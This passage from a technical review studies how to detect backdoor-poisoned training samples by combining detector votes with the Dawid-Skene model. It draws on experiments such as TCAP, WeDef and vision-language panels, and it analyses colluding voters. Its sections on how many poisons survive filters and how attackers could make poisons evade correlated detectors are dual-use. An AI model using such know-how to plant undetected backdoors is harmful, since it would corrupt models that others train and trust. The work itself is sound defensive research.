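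SEPL combines the votes at two points. During training, it uses them to separate samples with trusted labels from doubtful ones, whose labels it then ignores. After training, it uses them to classify new images. Lu and Wang tested it on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with 25% of the training labels flipped at random. The test images were always in a style that was missing from the training data. The original network was right on 76.7% of them, and the combinations gave these results:

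| Combining votes in training | Combining votes on test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 75.7% |
| Average | Dawid-Skene | 81.2% |
| Dawid-Skene | Dawid-Skene | 81.0% |

On the test images, Dawid-Skene was 5.5 points better than averaging, which is hurt by the weak classifiers on the early layers. But during training, the step that resembles flagging bad samples, Dawid-Skene was no better than averaging. On two other image collections, averaging sometimes gave better results than Dawid-Skene during training.

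In its training step, SEPL treats a sample as doubtful if the combined prediction is uncertain, but it does not search for wrong labels by comparing that prediction with the given label. If all seven voters confidently chose a different class from the given one, SEPL would treat the sample as trusted and keep its wrong label. Lu and Wang also measured the accuracy of the final predictions, not the number of wrong labels found.

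### Combining data filters

Votes on whether to keep a sample are closer to what a defender needs. Huang, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Data Curation via Object Detection and Filter Ensembles*, combined such votes for DataComp, a competition in which entrants select training data from images and captions on the web. All entrants use the same training procedure, so the score depends on the data they select.

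Each voter was a filter that kept or dropped an image-caption pair, for example according to how well the caption matched the image. The latent label was whether the pair belonged in the best training set. To combine the votes, Huang and colleagues used the label model in Snorkel, which is related to Dawid-Skene and estimates the filters' accuracies from unlabelled votes. But they set the prevalence, here the share of pairs worth keeping, by hand. From a pool of 11.9 million pairs, the standard filters gave these results:

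| Rule | Pairs kept | Average score on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best single filter, as published | 3.84 million | 0.173 |
| Majority vote | 2.39 million | 0.168 |
| Label model, prevalence 20% | 2.49 million | 0.174 |
| Label model, prevalence 30% | 3.20 million | 0.175 |
| Label model, prevalence 50% | 6.38 million | 0.153 |

With a prevalence of 20%, the label model kept almost as many pairs as majority vote and scored 0.006 higher. This is weak evidence that it chose better pairs, because when Huang and colleagues reran the best single filter on the pairs they could download, it scored 0.168 instead of the published 0.173, a difference nearly as large as the gain. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, majority vote did slightly better than any version of the label model.

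The assumed prevalence mattered far more than the choice between the label model and majority vote. With an assumed prevalence of 50%, the label model did worse than both majority vote and the best single filter. Huang and colleagues could draw on earlier research on good dataset sizes and measure the result on the test tasks. A defender would have no comparable test, because a backdoored model can perform well on ordinary tasks.

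Adding more filters did not reliably help either. Huang and colleagues built new ones using a program that looks for the objects mentioned in a caption. Adding all of them lowered the score from 0.175 to 0.169, while adding only the two based on the program's confidence raised it to 0.180. Many of the filters used the same caption-matching score, so their errors were probably related. The gain from the best combination is likely to be somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared the combinations on the same tasks they used for the final score.

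### From scores to votes

Most of the detectors in these experiments produce a continuous suspicion score, and the threshold that turns it into a vote can matter more than the method that combines the votes. In Klie and colleagues' comparison, single prediction and Confident Learning used the same trained models. Single prediction flags an item if another class has a higher probability than the given label, while Confident Learning flags it if the given label's probability is below a threshold learned from the model's average confidence. Single prediction had the higher F1 on a set of travel requests (0.81 compared with 0.35), but Confident Learning did better on a set of words labelled by part of speech (0.80 compared with 0.69).

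A threshold also discards the difference between slightly suspicious and very suspicious items. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and a detector's scores fall into three bands:

| Score | Share of wrong labels | Share of correct labels | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 0.5% | 81% |
| Middle | 40% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Low | 20% | 90% | 1% |

If the detector votes 1 for the top two bands, its TPR is 0.80 and its FPR is 0.10. Every flagged item then gets the same 30% estimated chance of being mislabelled, which is much too low for the high band and too high for the middle one. The defender could instead treat the bands as three possible votes. Dawid-Skene would then estimate two probabilities per class instead of one, although the extra estimates for the rare class would be uncertain.

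Lu and Wang avoid thresholds by using fractional votes. If a classifier gives a class a probability of 0.7, it casts 0.7 of a vote for that class and divides the remaining 0.3 among the other classes. This keeps more information than whole votes, but they still switched to whole votes for the final predictions on one of their image collections. Fractional votes also depend on the quality of the probabilities, because an overconfident classifier casts almost a whole vote even when it is often wrong.

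A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions made with 0.8 confidence should be correct. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) tested whether calibration helps four detectors on 19 datasets. The wrong labels came from simple rules, such as one that marks a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant". The researchers removed the most suspicious items, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on correctly labelled test data.

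Without calibration, the detectors removed too many items from the smaller classes, because the underlying models were less confident about them. In a set of text messages where about 90% were legitimate, the five messages that one detector ranked most suspicious were all labelled "spam", and three of those labels were correct. After calibration, three of the top five messages were mislabelled, including two spam messages labelled as legitimate. Calibration significantly lowered the test loss for all four detectors. In the best cases, the result was almost as good as removing every mislabelled item and nothing else, although on several datasets calibration made little or no difference.

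These bad scores would particularly harm Dawid-Skene, because the detectors would raise false alarms on the same items. Suppose three detectors each flag 40% of the correctly labelled items in a class that makes up a tenth of the data, and 2% of the correctly labelled items elsewhere. Each has an overall FPR of 5.8%. If their false alarms were independent, all three would flag about 2 of 10,000 correctly labelled items, but here all three would flag about 64, nearly all from the small class. EM could then build its positive class partly from these correctly labelled items. Calibrating the detectors, or setting a separate threshold for each class, would reduce this shared error.

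Calibration required trusted examples, though far fewer than estimating error rates would. A few dozen were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. The examples needed only correct class labels, so nobody had to find verified errors first. When the calibration examples contained the same kinds of errors as the training data, the calibrated detectors were no worse than the originals, but not clearly better. This may explain why Klie and colleagues, who calibrated on the noisy labels, found a significant improvement in only two of twelve combinations of method and task.

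Chibane and colleagues also used correctly labelled data to decide how much to remove. They tried removing between 10% and 90% of the items and kept the version with the lowest loss on a clean validation set, but this test could miss a backdoor.

### Random errors and planted ones

Random label errors follow no pattern, so a classifier that has not seen the mislabelled item will usually predict the correct class and expose the error. An attacker's errors often follow a pattern that the classifier can learn. Suppose 100 documents contain the same rare phrase. If five have random wrong labels, the classifier still learns the correct class from the other 95. If an attacker gives all 100 the same wrong label, ten-fold cross-validation holds out about ten at a time and trains on the other 90 or so. The classifier can learn the attacker's label from those, and then it votes 0 on the held-out poisons.

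Adding more classifiers may not help, because they would all learn the same pattern from the same data, and Dawid-Skene would treat their agreement as strong evidence that the labels were correct.

Even ordinary errors are hard to find when they are systematic. In CoNLL-2003, a set of news reports with names marked, annotators sometimes labelled sports teams as places and sometimes as organisations. Klie and colleagues tested 16 detection methods and found that such inconsistencies made up about three quarters of the 165 errors that fewer than four methods caught. Neither the single prediction nor Dawid-Skene found any of the inconsistencies among those 165. Such inconsistencies occur so often that a model learns them as if they were correct.

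Random errors were often easier to find than real ones. Dawid-Skene's F1 was 0.83 on the travel requests, which had random errors, but 0.33 on film reviews and 0.30 on CoNLL-2003, which both had real errors. However, it scored only 0.35 on another set of film reviews with random errors. The two scores on real errors may also be too high, because people had checked only the labels that an earlier detection method flagged. Errors that such methods miss could therefore be absent from the answer key.

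The experiments also had a larger share of bad samples than a poisoning attack may need. Ali and colleagues mislabelled at least 5% of the data and Lu and Wang usually 25%, while an attack may succeed with far less than 1%.

The detectors could also rank differently on backdoored samples. Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor did badly on flipped labels, but a trigger changes a sample's features and might make it stand out. A defender who dropped or down-weighted detectors for doing badly on ordinary label errors could lose the ones best at finding backdoors.

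## Experiments on poisoned training data

### Attention heads as voters

Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, applied the Dawid-Skene model directly to poisoned training data. They wanted to protect services that fine-tune a model on data that customers upload. Their experiments used models that answer questions about images. In most tests, Liu and colleagues planted a trigger in 10% of the training samples and changed those samples' answers to "Backdoor Attack!".

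The voters are attention heads, parts of a neural network that control how much each earlier piece of the input contributes to the next output. In a backdoored model, a trigger changes how a few heads divide their attention between the system instructions, the image and the user's question. Some of these heads shift attention from the instructions to the image, while others do the opposite. The method uses this change as follows:

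1. Fine-tune the model on the customer's data, including any poison, and run it on every training sample.
2. For each head in the last eight layers, measure the share of attention that goes to the system instructions, which are the same for every sample.
3. Fit a mixture of one to five bell curves to each head's shares, and split the curves into a small suspicious group and a large normal one. Keep the ten heads whose two groups overlap least.
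4. Let each of these heads vote 1 on a sample if the sample's probability of belonging to the suspicious group is above 0.0001.
5. Fit Dawid-Skene to the votes and delete every sample with a posterior above 0.5.

To measure what the fifth step contributes, Liu and colleagues replaced Dawid-Skene with "simple mean aggregation". The attack was Blend, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image. The F1 scores were:

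| Model | Dawid-Skene | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 98.3% | 51.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 98.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.0% | 63.0% |

These gains of 32 to 47 points are far larger than those on crowdsourced labels or language-model judges. Part of the difference may come from using the mean as the alternative. The heads flag samples readily at a voting threshold of 0.0001, and the description of the comparison gives no cut-off for the mean. A stricter cut-off might have narrowed the gap.

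The full method also worked on other triggers. Across five attacks and three models, its precision was at least 87% and its recall at least 70%. Liu and colleagues then retrained the models without the flagged samples. Before retraining, the Blend attack had succeeded on at least 85% of triggered images in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. Afterwards, it succeeded on at most 6.2% in 14 combinations and on 15.6% in the other, where the method had missed 7% of the poisons.

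Liu and colleagues treat the heads as independent annotators but report no test of this assumption. Independence is doubtful because the ten heads belong to one network and the method picks them for showing the same kind of split.

The results also depend on the number of heads. For SIG, an attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the image, the F1 scores on LLaVA-NeXT were:

| Heads | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
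|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1.4% | 62.1% | 89.7% | 79.7% | 77.1% |

With six heads, the precision and recall imply that the method flagged about 226 samples, only 6 of them poisoned. A random set of that size would have contained about 22 poisoned samples. EM had evidently based its positive class on something other than poisoning, and a defender could not have detected this from the F1 score, which requires knowing which samples are poisoned. Liu and colleagues used ten heads for every model and dataset instead of adjusting the number to each case, but the test that supports this choice used known poisons.

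The lowest poison rate they tried was 5%. At that rate the method still found every sample from BadNet, an attack that adds a small patch, with no false alarms. On SIG, halving the poison rate from 10% to 5% left recall at 82% but lowered precision from 99% to 81%. These figures imply the FPR rose from about 0.1% to about 1%. If it stayed at 1% and only 0.5% of the samples were poisoned, about 30% of the flags would be correct.

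The poisoned samples were also unusually easy to find by other means. They all had the same conspicuous answer, which anyone counting repeated answers would have noticed. None of the attacks was clean-label.

### A procedure for several detectors

Ten heads of one network offer little variety as detectors. No published experiment seems to have applied Dawid-Skene to detectors that work in different ways, such as a nearest-neighbour check, a loss filter and a language-model judge. The steps below for combining such detectors are derived from the model's theory, and nobody seems to have tested them together.

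1. Choose at least three detectors that use different signals, and preferably five or more, because three leave almost no way to test the fit.
2. Fix each detector's threshold before combining any votes. Use a separate threshold for each class if the detector's scores have different scales in different classes.
3. Record the votes, and leave a gap where a detector gives none.
4. Fit the model to the whole dataset. If an attacker may have targeted one class, fit it to the samples of each class as well.
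5. Run EM from several starting points, with pseudo-counts to prevent rates of exactly 0 or 1.
6. Check the estimates. Compare each estimated FPR with the detector's flag rate on verified clean samples, look for covariances that the model does not explain, and read some of the samples with the highest posteriors.
7. Delete a sample if its posterior is above c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), where c_FP is the cost of deleting a clean sample and c_FN is the cost of keeping a poisoned one.

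The fourth step makes poison less rare. Suppose 250 of 50,000 samples are poisoned, there are ten equally large classes, and all the poisoned samples have the same false label. They then make up 0.5% of the dataset but almost 5% of the class with that label.

Attackers don't always put all their poison in one class. FLIP, the label-only attack that Dey and Islam studied, chooses both the images and their new labels by optimisation. When its goal was to make the model classify triggered trucks as deer, only 1,209 of the 1,500 flipped labels were "deer". A perfect search of the deer class would have missed the other 291. When the goal was to make the model classify dogs as cats, 1,499 of the flipped labels were "cat".

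Fitting each class separately also creates a problem, because most classes may contain no poison. EM still splits those classes into two groups, which may only separate tidy samples from messy ones. The defender should therefore compare results across classes before deleting anything. If the positive group is about 3% of the samples in nine classes but 8% in the tenth, the defender should inspect the tenth more closely. The model can also fail on a class with two types of poison, because the detectors that catch one type may rarely agree with those that catch the other.

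The cut-off in the last step is the earlier 1 / (1 + c), written with two separate costs. It follows from comparing expected costs. If a sample has posterior q, deleting it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_FP, and keeping it has an expected cost of q × c_FN. Deletion is cheaper when

q × c_FN > (1 − q) × c_FP,

which rearranges to q > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN). If keeping a poison is 49 times as costly as deleting a clean sample, the cut-off is 1/50, or 0.02.

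In the running example of 10,000 samples, the prevalence of poison is also 0.02, so the defender would delete every sample whose votes raise its probability of being poisoned. This removes about 188 poisoned samples and 676 clean ones, compared with 126 and 49 at a cut-off of 0.5.

The rule requires calibrated posteriors. The malware tool ClarAVy produces overconfident ones, which would make a cut-off chosen from costs misleading. The rule also assigns the same cost to every missed poisoned sample, although a handful may have no effect while a few hundred plant a backdoor.

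### The same detector with different features

The first step of the procedure calls for different signals, and different formulas alone may not supply them. Dey and Islam ran one nearest-neighbour check on one set of flipped labels, those meant to turn dogs into cats, and changed only the network that supplied the image features:

| Source of the features | AUC |
|---|---|
| A network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
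| DINOv2, a public image network that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| The first network's design, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training on the poisoned labels makes a network place the mislabelled dogs among the cats, so their neighbours' labels match the false one. The last row is a control, since a defender who had the correct labels would not need to check them. It shows that the low score in the top row comes from fitting the poisoned labels, not from the network's design.

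Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SPECTRE are also more likely to share errors when they use features from a network that has fitted the poison, because the attack may hide the same poisoned samples from all three. Running the same detector on features from two unrelated networks may provide more independent votes than running two different detectors on one network.

Some detectors can still work when the features are poisoned. SPECTRE reduced FLIP's success rate on trucks and deer to 0.97%, and the retrained model was 90.94% accurate. But it did so by deleting 20% of every class, or 10,000 samples in total. Since the dataset contained only 1,500 poisons, at least 85% of the deleted samples were clean.

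A simpler check on DINOv2 features compared each image with the average features of every class. It deleted only 6% of the data, and the retrained model had higher accuracy and lower attack success. But on three other pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack survived this check.

Better detection scores did not always mean a safer model. Confident Learning had a higher AUC than the class-average check on two of the four pairs, including dogs and cats. Yet on dogs and cats, the model trained after Confident Learning's deletions had 2.6 times the attack success of the model trained after the class-average check's deletions. Beyond a certain point, removing more poisons also stopped lowering attack success. Researchers testing the procedure should therefore retrain a model and attack it, as well as count the poisons they caught.

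### Five vision-language models

A vision-language model can describe anything suspicious in an image. In *From Detection to Correction* (2025), Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues asked five of these models to check 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and two face datasets, PubFig and LFW. They read each answer, recorded it as a vote and took the majority.

The published percentages correspond to these counts. Each cell gives the number of poisoned images found, followed by the number of clean images flagged.

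| | PubFig (10 poisoned, 90 clean) | LFW (17 poisoned, 83 clean) | CIFAR-10 (10 poisoned, 90 clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 8, 12 | 17, 17 | 10, 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10, 35 | 17, 22 | 10, 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7, 43 | 17, 6 | 0, 0 |
| o4-mini-high | 10, 1 | 17, 0 | 10, 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10, 0 | 17, 0 | 10, 2 |
| Majority vote | 10, 5 | 17, 1 | 10, 2 |

Majority vote found all 37 poisoned samples but raised eight false alarms. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini-high also found all 37, and each raised only two. The vote did worse than the best single model on every dataset, but it didn't require knowing in advance which model was best.

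Dawid-Skene could improve on a majority vote for a panel like this, because the models differ so much in quality. Wahida and colleagues did not try it, and ten poisons would be very few for estimating a TPR. The defender would also need to fit Dawid-Skene to each dataset separately. Claude Sonnet 4 found every poison in LFW and none in CIFAR-10, so a single TPR for all three datasets would be badly wrong.

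The counts also suggest that the models tend to flag the same clean images by mistake. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of cases in which at least three of the five models flagged the same clean image would be below three for the whole experiment, but there were eight. Eight cases are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but independent mistakes would produce eight or more only about 1% of the time.

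The instructions made the task easier by listing possible triggers, including stickers and unnatural makeup, and makeup was one of the triggers in the test. Finding all 37 poisoned images is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 8%, at 95% confidence. The majority vote flagged 3% of the clean images. If 0.5% of images were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, only about 14% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

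### A classifier that never saw the labels

Dey and Islam's results support using detectors that have not learned from the poisoned labels. In *WeDef*, Jin, Wang and Shang (2022) built such a detector for text and tested whether its mistakes were independent of the attacker's changes.

They trained a weak classifier on the suspect texts without using the given labels. One version, TwoSeeds, starts with two typical words for each class, such as "good" for positive film reviews. It labels the texts that contain those words and learns from them. Another version, XClass, starts with only the names of the classes. Each version flags a text if its prediction differs from the given label.

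The method assumes that a trigger does not change the weak classifier's prediction. If an attacker adds a trigger to a negative review and relabels it as positive, the classifier should still recognise the review as negative and flag it. The poison rate among the texts that it doesn't flag is then

π(1 − TPR) / [π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)].

Suppose the task has two classes and the classifier is right 80% of the time on each. It then flags 80% of the poisons and 20% of the clean texts. If 5% of the texts are poisoned, the defender keeps 77% of the data, and the poison rate falls to 1.3%.

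Jin and colleagues checked the assumption in two ways. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, adding triggers changed between 2% and 7% of the weak classifiers' predictions. They also measured the classifiers' error rates on separate test texts, with and without triggers, and used these rates to predict how much poison would remain in the training data:

| Data and trigger | Classifier | Predicted poison rate | Actual poison rate |
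|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews, inserted words | TwoSeeds | 1.61% | 1.58% |
| Long film reviews, inserted sentences | XClass | 0.61% | 0.57% |
| SST-2, inserted sentences | XClass | 0.11% | 0.26% |
| SST-2, unusual sentence structure | TwoSeeds | 7.28% | 5.65% |

The predictions were close on the long IMDb reviews and less accurate on SST-2. Jin and colleagues conclude that their independence assumptions are "most likely true".

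This is evidence that error rates measured on one set of texts can carry over to another. But it concerns one detector at a time, and Dawid-Skene also requires that detectors err independently of each other. Two weak classifiers that learned from the same seed words may not meet this requirement, because both could misread the same sarcastic review.

The test also shows why it matters to use separate error rates for poisoned and ordinary texts. On SST-2 with inserted words, XClass caught about 98% of the poisoned texts but was right on only 78% of the ordinary ones, because it assigned too many texts to one class. A formula that used a single accuracy for both kinds of text predicted that 1.38% of the remaining texts would be poisoned, but the actual figure was 0.20%.

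Jin and colleagues' analysis assumes that the attacker chooses texts at random. A more careful attacker could break the independence they found by choosing negative reviews that contain the word "good", which would make TwoSeeds more likely to agree with the false labels.

WeDef uses the weak classifier as a starting point. It retrains a simple classifier on the texts whose labels seem reliable, then trains another model to tell the most suspicious texts from the most reliable ones. This second model can learn what the triggers look like. On the long film reviews, the percentages of triggered texts that still fooled the final model were:

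| Defence | Inserted words | Inserted sentences | Unusual sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ONION | 25% | 99% | 94% |
| BFClass | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| WeDef with XClass | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Training on clean data only | 17% | 14% | 16% |

The last row is above zero because even a clean model misclassifies some reviews. ONION and BFClass, which look for suspicious words, barely affected the other two kinds of trigger. WeDef covers more kinds of trigger, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not work on clean-label attacks.

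### Contributors and users as voters

A defender who knows where each sample came from can also use the sources as voters. Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, divided each of three image datasets among five contributors. One to three contributors were attackers, who each supplied 10% of the data. Each attacker put a trigger on all their images and gave them all one false label.

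The defence trains one classifier for each contributor, using that contributor's labels and everyone else's images without their labels. A trigger should therefore fool only the classifier that learned from the attacker who planted it. All five classifiers vote on each new image, and a method called OpinionRank combines their votes. OpinionRank serves the same purpose as Dawid-Skene but uses a ranking based on a graph of the voters' answers.

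With one attacker, an ordinary classifier trained on all the CIFAR-10 data correctly classified 87% of normal test images but only 12% of triggered ones. The combined classifiers correctly classified 93% of both. With three attackers, they correctly classified about 93% of normal images and of images with each attacker's trigger. Results on handwritten digits and traffic signs were similar. The higher accuracy on normal images may have little to do with voting, because the combined classifiers used different networks and training methods.

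The defence worked even though three of the five contributors were attackers. Each attacker had a different trigger and a different target class, so any given trigger should have fooled only one voter in five. A plain majority vote could also have worked here, but Dawson and colleagues did not report one for comparison. If the three attackers had shared a trigger and a target, they would have controlled most of the votes.

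The experiment classified new images and did not flag training samples. To flag them, a defender could have the classifiers vote on the true class of each training image, as in the earlier checks for wrong labels. The vote would exclude the classifier trained on that image, because it has learned the image's given label. The defender would also need enough data from each contributor to train a useful classifier, and pages from millions of websites often don't provide that.

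In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) used people as voters. Chatbot developers may ask users to label messages as safe or unsafe and then train on the answers, so trolls can poison the data with false labels. Ilagan had several users label each message and combined their answers with latent class analysis, which in this setting is the same as the Dawid-Skene model with two classes and separate error rates for each user. Ilagan assumed that the larger class was the safe one.

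The messages were real but the users were simulated. In each run, 50 users labelled 200 messages, with five labels per message, so each user labelled about 20. Honest users gave a wrong label 5% of the time. Either 50% or 90% of the users were trolls, who tampered with 80% or 95% of their labels. "Diligent" trolls reversed the correct label, while "lazy" trolls chose one at random.

Suppose 90% of the users are trolls who tamper with 95% of their labels. If the trolls are diligent, a majority vote of five users would be right on only about 2% of messages. Latent class analysis was still highly accurate with diligent trolls, and always beat majority vote. With lazy trolls, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than majority vote.

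The difference comes from each detector's gap, its TPR minus its FPR. A diligent troll labels 5% of unsafe messages and 95% of safe messages as unsafe, a gap of −0.90. The model can reverse these votes and use them almost as if they came from an honest user. A lazy troll has a TPR of 0.525 and an FPR of 0.475, a gap of only 0.05. With 45 lazy trolls and five honest users, 45 of the 50 users provide almost no information, and few messages have labels from two honest users.

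A poisoning detector that is consistently wrong could be useful for the same reason, while a panel of nearly random detectors would not be. But Ilagan's simulated users err independently given the true label, so the experiment can't show how well the model works when errors are correlated. At least 10% of the messages were also unsafe, which is far more than the share of poisoned samples in a realistic training set.

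### How many poisons a filter can miss

Since about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues found, a defender has to judge a filter by the number of poisons left over as well as by the percentage it catches. If an attacker plants N poisons, fewer than 250 remain only when the filter's TPR is above 1 − 250/N:

| Poisons planted | TPR needed |
|---|---|
| 500 | more than 50% |
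| 1,000 | more than 75% |
| 10,000 | more than 97.5% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.75% |

The size of the dataset does not appear in this calculation, but it does affect the number of false alarms. In a dataset of ten million documents, a filter with an FPR of 1% would delete about 100,000 clean ones.

WeDef's results on AG News, a set of 120,000 news reports, show how much a few remaining poisons can matter. The attacker inserted sentences into 6,000 of the reports (5%). Based on the published percentages, the version with TwoSeeds removed about 96% of these poisons and left about 255, but the attack still succeeded 89% of the time on the retrained model. The version with XClass left about 74 poisons, and the attack succeeded 5% of the time, close to the 3% for a model trained on clean data.

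No single number of remaining poisoned samples is safe in every case. When the attacker inserted words instead of sentences, TwoSeeds left about 240 poisoned samples, but the attack succeeded only 22% of the time. The models were also small text classifiers, so the similarity between these results and Souly and colleagues' figure may be a coincidence.

A filter that misses some poisons can still force an attacker to plant more of them. If it catches a fraction TPR of the poisons, an attacker who needs 250 to survive must plant 250 / (1 − TPR). In the running example, deleting samples with a posterior above 0.25 catches 79% of the poisons, so the attacker would need to plant about 1,200. Lowering the cut-off to 0.02 would raise that number to about 4,300, but the defender would lose 7% of the clean data.

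When an attacker plants more poisons, the covariances between informative detectors grow, which gives Dawid-Skene more evidence. An attacker may therefore gain more by making each poison harder to detect than by planting more. Some poisons leave no signal that current data filters can detect, so no method of combining those filters' votes can find them.

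## Tests with dishonest voters

If the votes come from people or outside services, an attacker may control some of the voters and choose their answers, like the trolls in Ilagan's simulation. If the defender runs all the detectors, the attacker controls only the samples, but can design them so that honest detectors make the same mistake. Most tests of Dawid-Skene against dishonest voters come from crowdsourcing, where controlling some of the voters is the more natural attack.

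### Random voters and liars

As shown earlier, the model gives no weight to a voter who answers at random and reads the votes of a habitual liar in reverse. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turn this into a spammer score, which is the square of the gap:

score = (TPR − FPR)².

A random voter scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Squaring removes the sign, so a voter who lies 95% of the time scores 0.81, the same as a voter who is right 95% of the time.

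Raykar and Yu state that EM automatically reverses the votes of liars. Kühne and Böhm dispute this in *Protecting the Dawid-Skene Algorithm against Low-Competence Raters and Collusion Attacks*. They simulated 20 or 50 voters and 400 items, with two equally common classes. When the voters differed widely in accuracy, Dawid-Skene beat majority vote if their average accuracy was above 50%, but did worse if it was below 50%. With the average below 50%, EM started from majority labels that were mostly wrong, so it gave the best voters the lowest estimated accuracies. Panels with such low average accuracy are rare, but Kühne and Böhm cite a study in which crowd workers averaged only 35% accuracy on one yes-or-no task.

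The disagreement arises from the mirror image, the solution with swapped class names. EM reaches this solution when it starts from majority vote and most answers are lies. Ilagan avoided the problem by assuming that the larger class was the safe one. A defender looking for rare poison can make the same assumption, but it would not have helped with two equally common classes.

Trusted examples can also lead EM to the right solution, though sometimes it takes many of them. In one of Kühne and Böhm's runs, where the voters' average accuracy was 40%, adding trusted examples one at a time changed little until the 63rd, which reversed almost all the labels. Stable labels are therefore weak evidence that EM has found the right solution.

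### Removing random voters

Random voters have no effect only if the model knows that they are random. With few items, some of them agree with the good voters by chance and receive weight they don't deserve. Raykar and Yu designed a version of EM, called SpEM, that removes them. It gives each voter j a prior that favours a gap of zero:

prior ∝ exp(−λⱼ(TPRⱼ − FPRⱼ)² / 2).

The larger λⱼ is, the more strongly the prior pulls the voter's estimated gap towards zero. SpEM alternates between running EM with the current priors and re-estimating each λⱼ from the votes, which lowers it for good voters and raises it for random ones. Once a voter's λⱼ exceeds a tenth of the number of items that voter labelled, SpEM drops the voter and continues with the rest.

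Raykar and Yu simulated five good voters and up to 100 random ones voting on 100 items, half of them positive. SpEM identified almost 90% of the random voters, compared with about 40% for ordinary EM. It also ranked the items somewhat better than EM when more than 70% of the voters were random. With more items, the two methods ranked them equally well.

Ordinary EM's 40% mostly reflects a narrow cut-off, so the comparison with 90% is less impressive than it looks. EM has no rule for removing voters, so Raykar and Yu counted a voter as random if the estimated gap was between −0.05 and 0.05. With 50 positive and 50 negative items, a coin-flipper's estimated gap has a standard error of 0.1, so only about 38% of coin-flippers would fall within that range even if the true labels were known.

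On real crowdsourced data, removing voters made almost no difference to accuracy:

| Task | Voters removed | SpEM | Dawid-Skene | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 11 of 39 | 91% | 90% | 76% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 12 of 164 | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| Order of two events | 3 of 76 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Emotion in headlines | 1 of 38 | 86% | 86% | 80% |

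The main benefit of removing voters is that a company can stop paying them. When Raykar and Yu made positive items rare in the simulation, majority vote appeared to rank the items better than either EM or SpEM, because there were too few positives to estimate the TPRs. This result is also relevant to a defender looking for poison.

### Voters who act together

Voters who coordinate are more dangerous than voters who answer at random. Like the copies of detector B, they can make the positive class of the model's latent label follow their votes instead of the poison.

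When poison is rare, dishonest voters can mislead the model without being a majority. Suppose two dishonest voters join A, B and C in the running example, and both flag the same 500 of the 10,000 samples, chosen without regard to poison. Compared with a model that has no positive class, a model whose positive class is those 500 samples has a log-likelihood about 1,985 higher, while one whose positive class is the poison gains only about 100. A defender who runs EM from several starting points and keeps the solution with the highest likelihood would therefore favour the one that matches the dishonest voters' flags.

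Honest voters are harder to outvote when both classes are common. Kühne and Böhm simulated 50 voters and 400 items, half of them positive. The colluders all answered "positive" on the same 30% of the items and skipped the rest, so they were right half the time. The honest voters' accuracies ranged from 35% to 95%. When the honest voters answered every item, the colluders' estimated accuracy rose sharply once they made up about 40% of the voters. When the honest voters answered very few items, the rise came at about 20%. Beyond that point, accepting the colluders' answers on some items leads the model to give them more weight on the others.

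The damage also spread to items the colluders never answered. Honest voters who disagreed with the colluders appeared less accurate, so the model gave them less weight on every item. For comparison, Kühne and Böhm replaced the colluders with voters who gave as many answers and made as many errors, but did not coordinate. These voters caused fewer errors, even when compared only with the errors on items the colluders never answered.

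### Choosing trusted examples

In the same simulation, verifying a random 5% of the items (20 items) reduced the colluders' gain in estimated accuracy to almost zero. The colluders would have answered about six of these items and all been wrong on about three. These few items help because the colluders all make the same mistakes, so each mistake found counts against the whole group.

Kühne and Böhm also tested whether the votes can guide the choice of items to verify. One strategy picks the items with the largest margin between the two answers, and another picks those with the smallest. A large margin can be a warning sign. If the classes are equally common and all voters have the same accuracy c, the odds that the majority is wrong are

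[(1 − c) / c]^margin.

If five voters are each right 40% of the time, a unanimous vote is wrong 88% of the time and a 3–2 vote 60% of the time. If they are each right 60% of the time, these figures fall to 12% and 40%. Checking close votes therefore finds more errors when voters are usually right, while checking lopsided votes finds more when they are usually wrong. Colluders also create lopsided votes by agreeing with each other.

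The best way to choose which items to verify depended on how many answers the honest voters gave. When each of them answered 40% of the items, random selection worked best, and choosing items with large margins was only slightly worse. In a second setting, modelled on an open online community, each honest voter answered about 2.6% of the items on average and the colluders shared 10%. Verifying the items with the largest margins then eliminated the colluders' gain once the defender checked more than 10% of the items, however many colluders there were. Verifying items with small margins was almost useless unless there were very few colluders or the defender checked more than 95% of the items.

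These results come only from simulations in which the experts were always right, and the strategy of verifying the samples with the largest margins needs changing when poison is rare. In the running example, A, B and C unanimously pass about 6,706 samples, of which about two are poisoned, and unanimously flag about 85. A defender who verified the largest margins would therefore check almost only passed samples. Kühne and Böhm's weighted version, which selects the most extreme posteriors, would go through all 6,706 before reaching a flagged sample. The defender should instead draw and verify a separate set of unanimously flagged samples, which would show whether a group of voters had captured the positive class.

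### Finding the group from its votes

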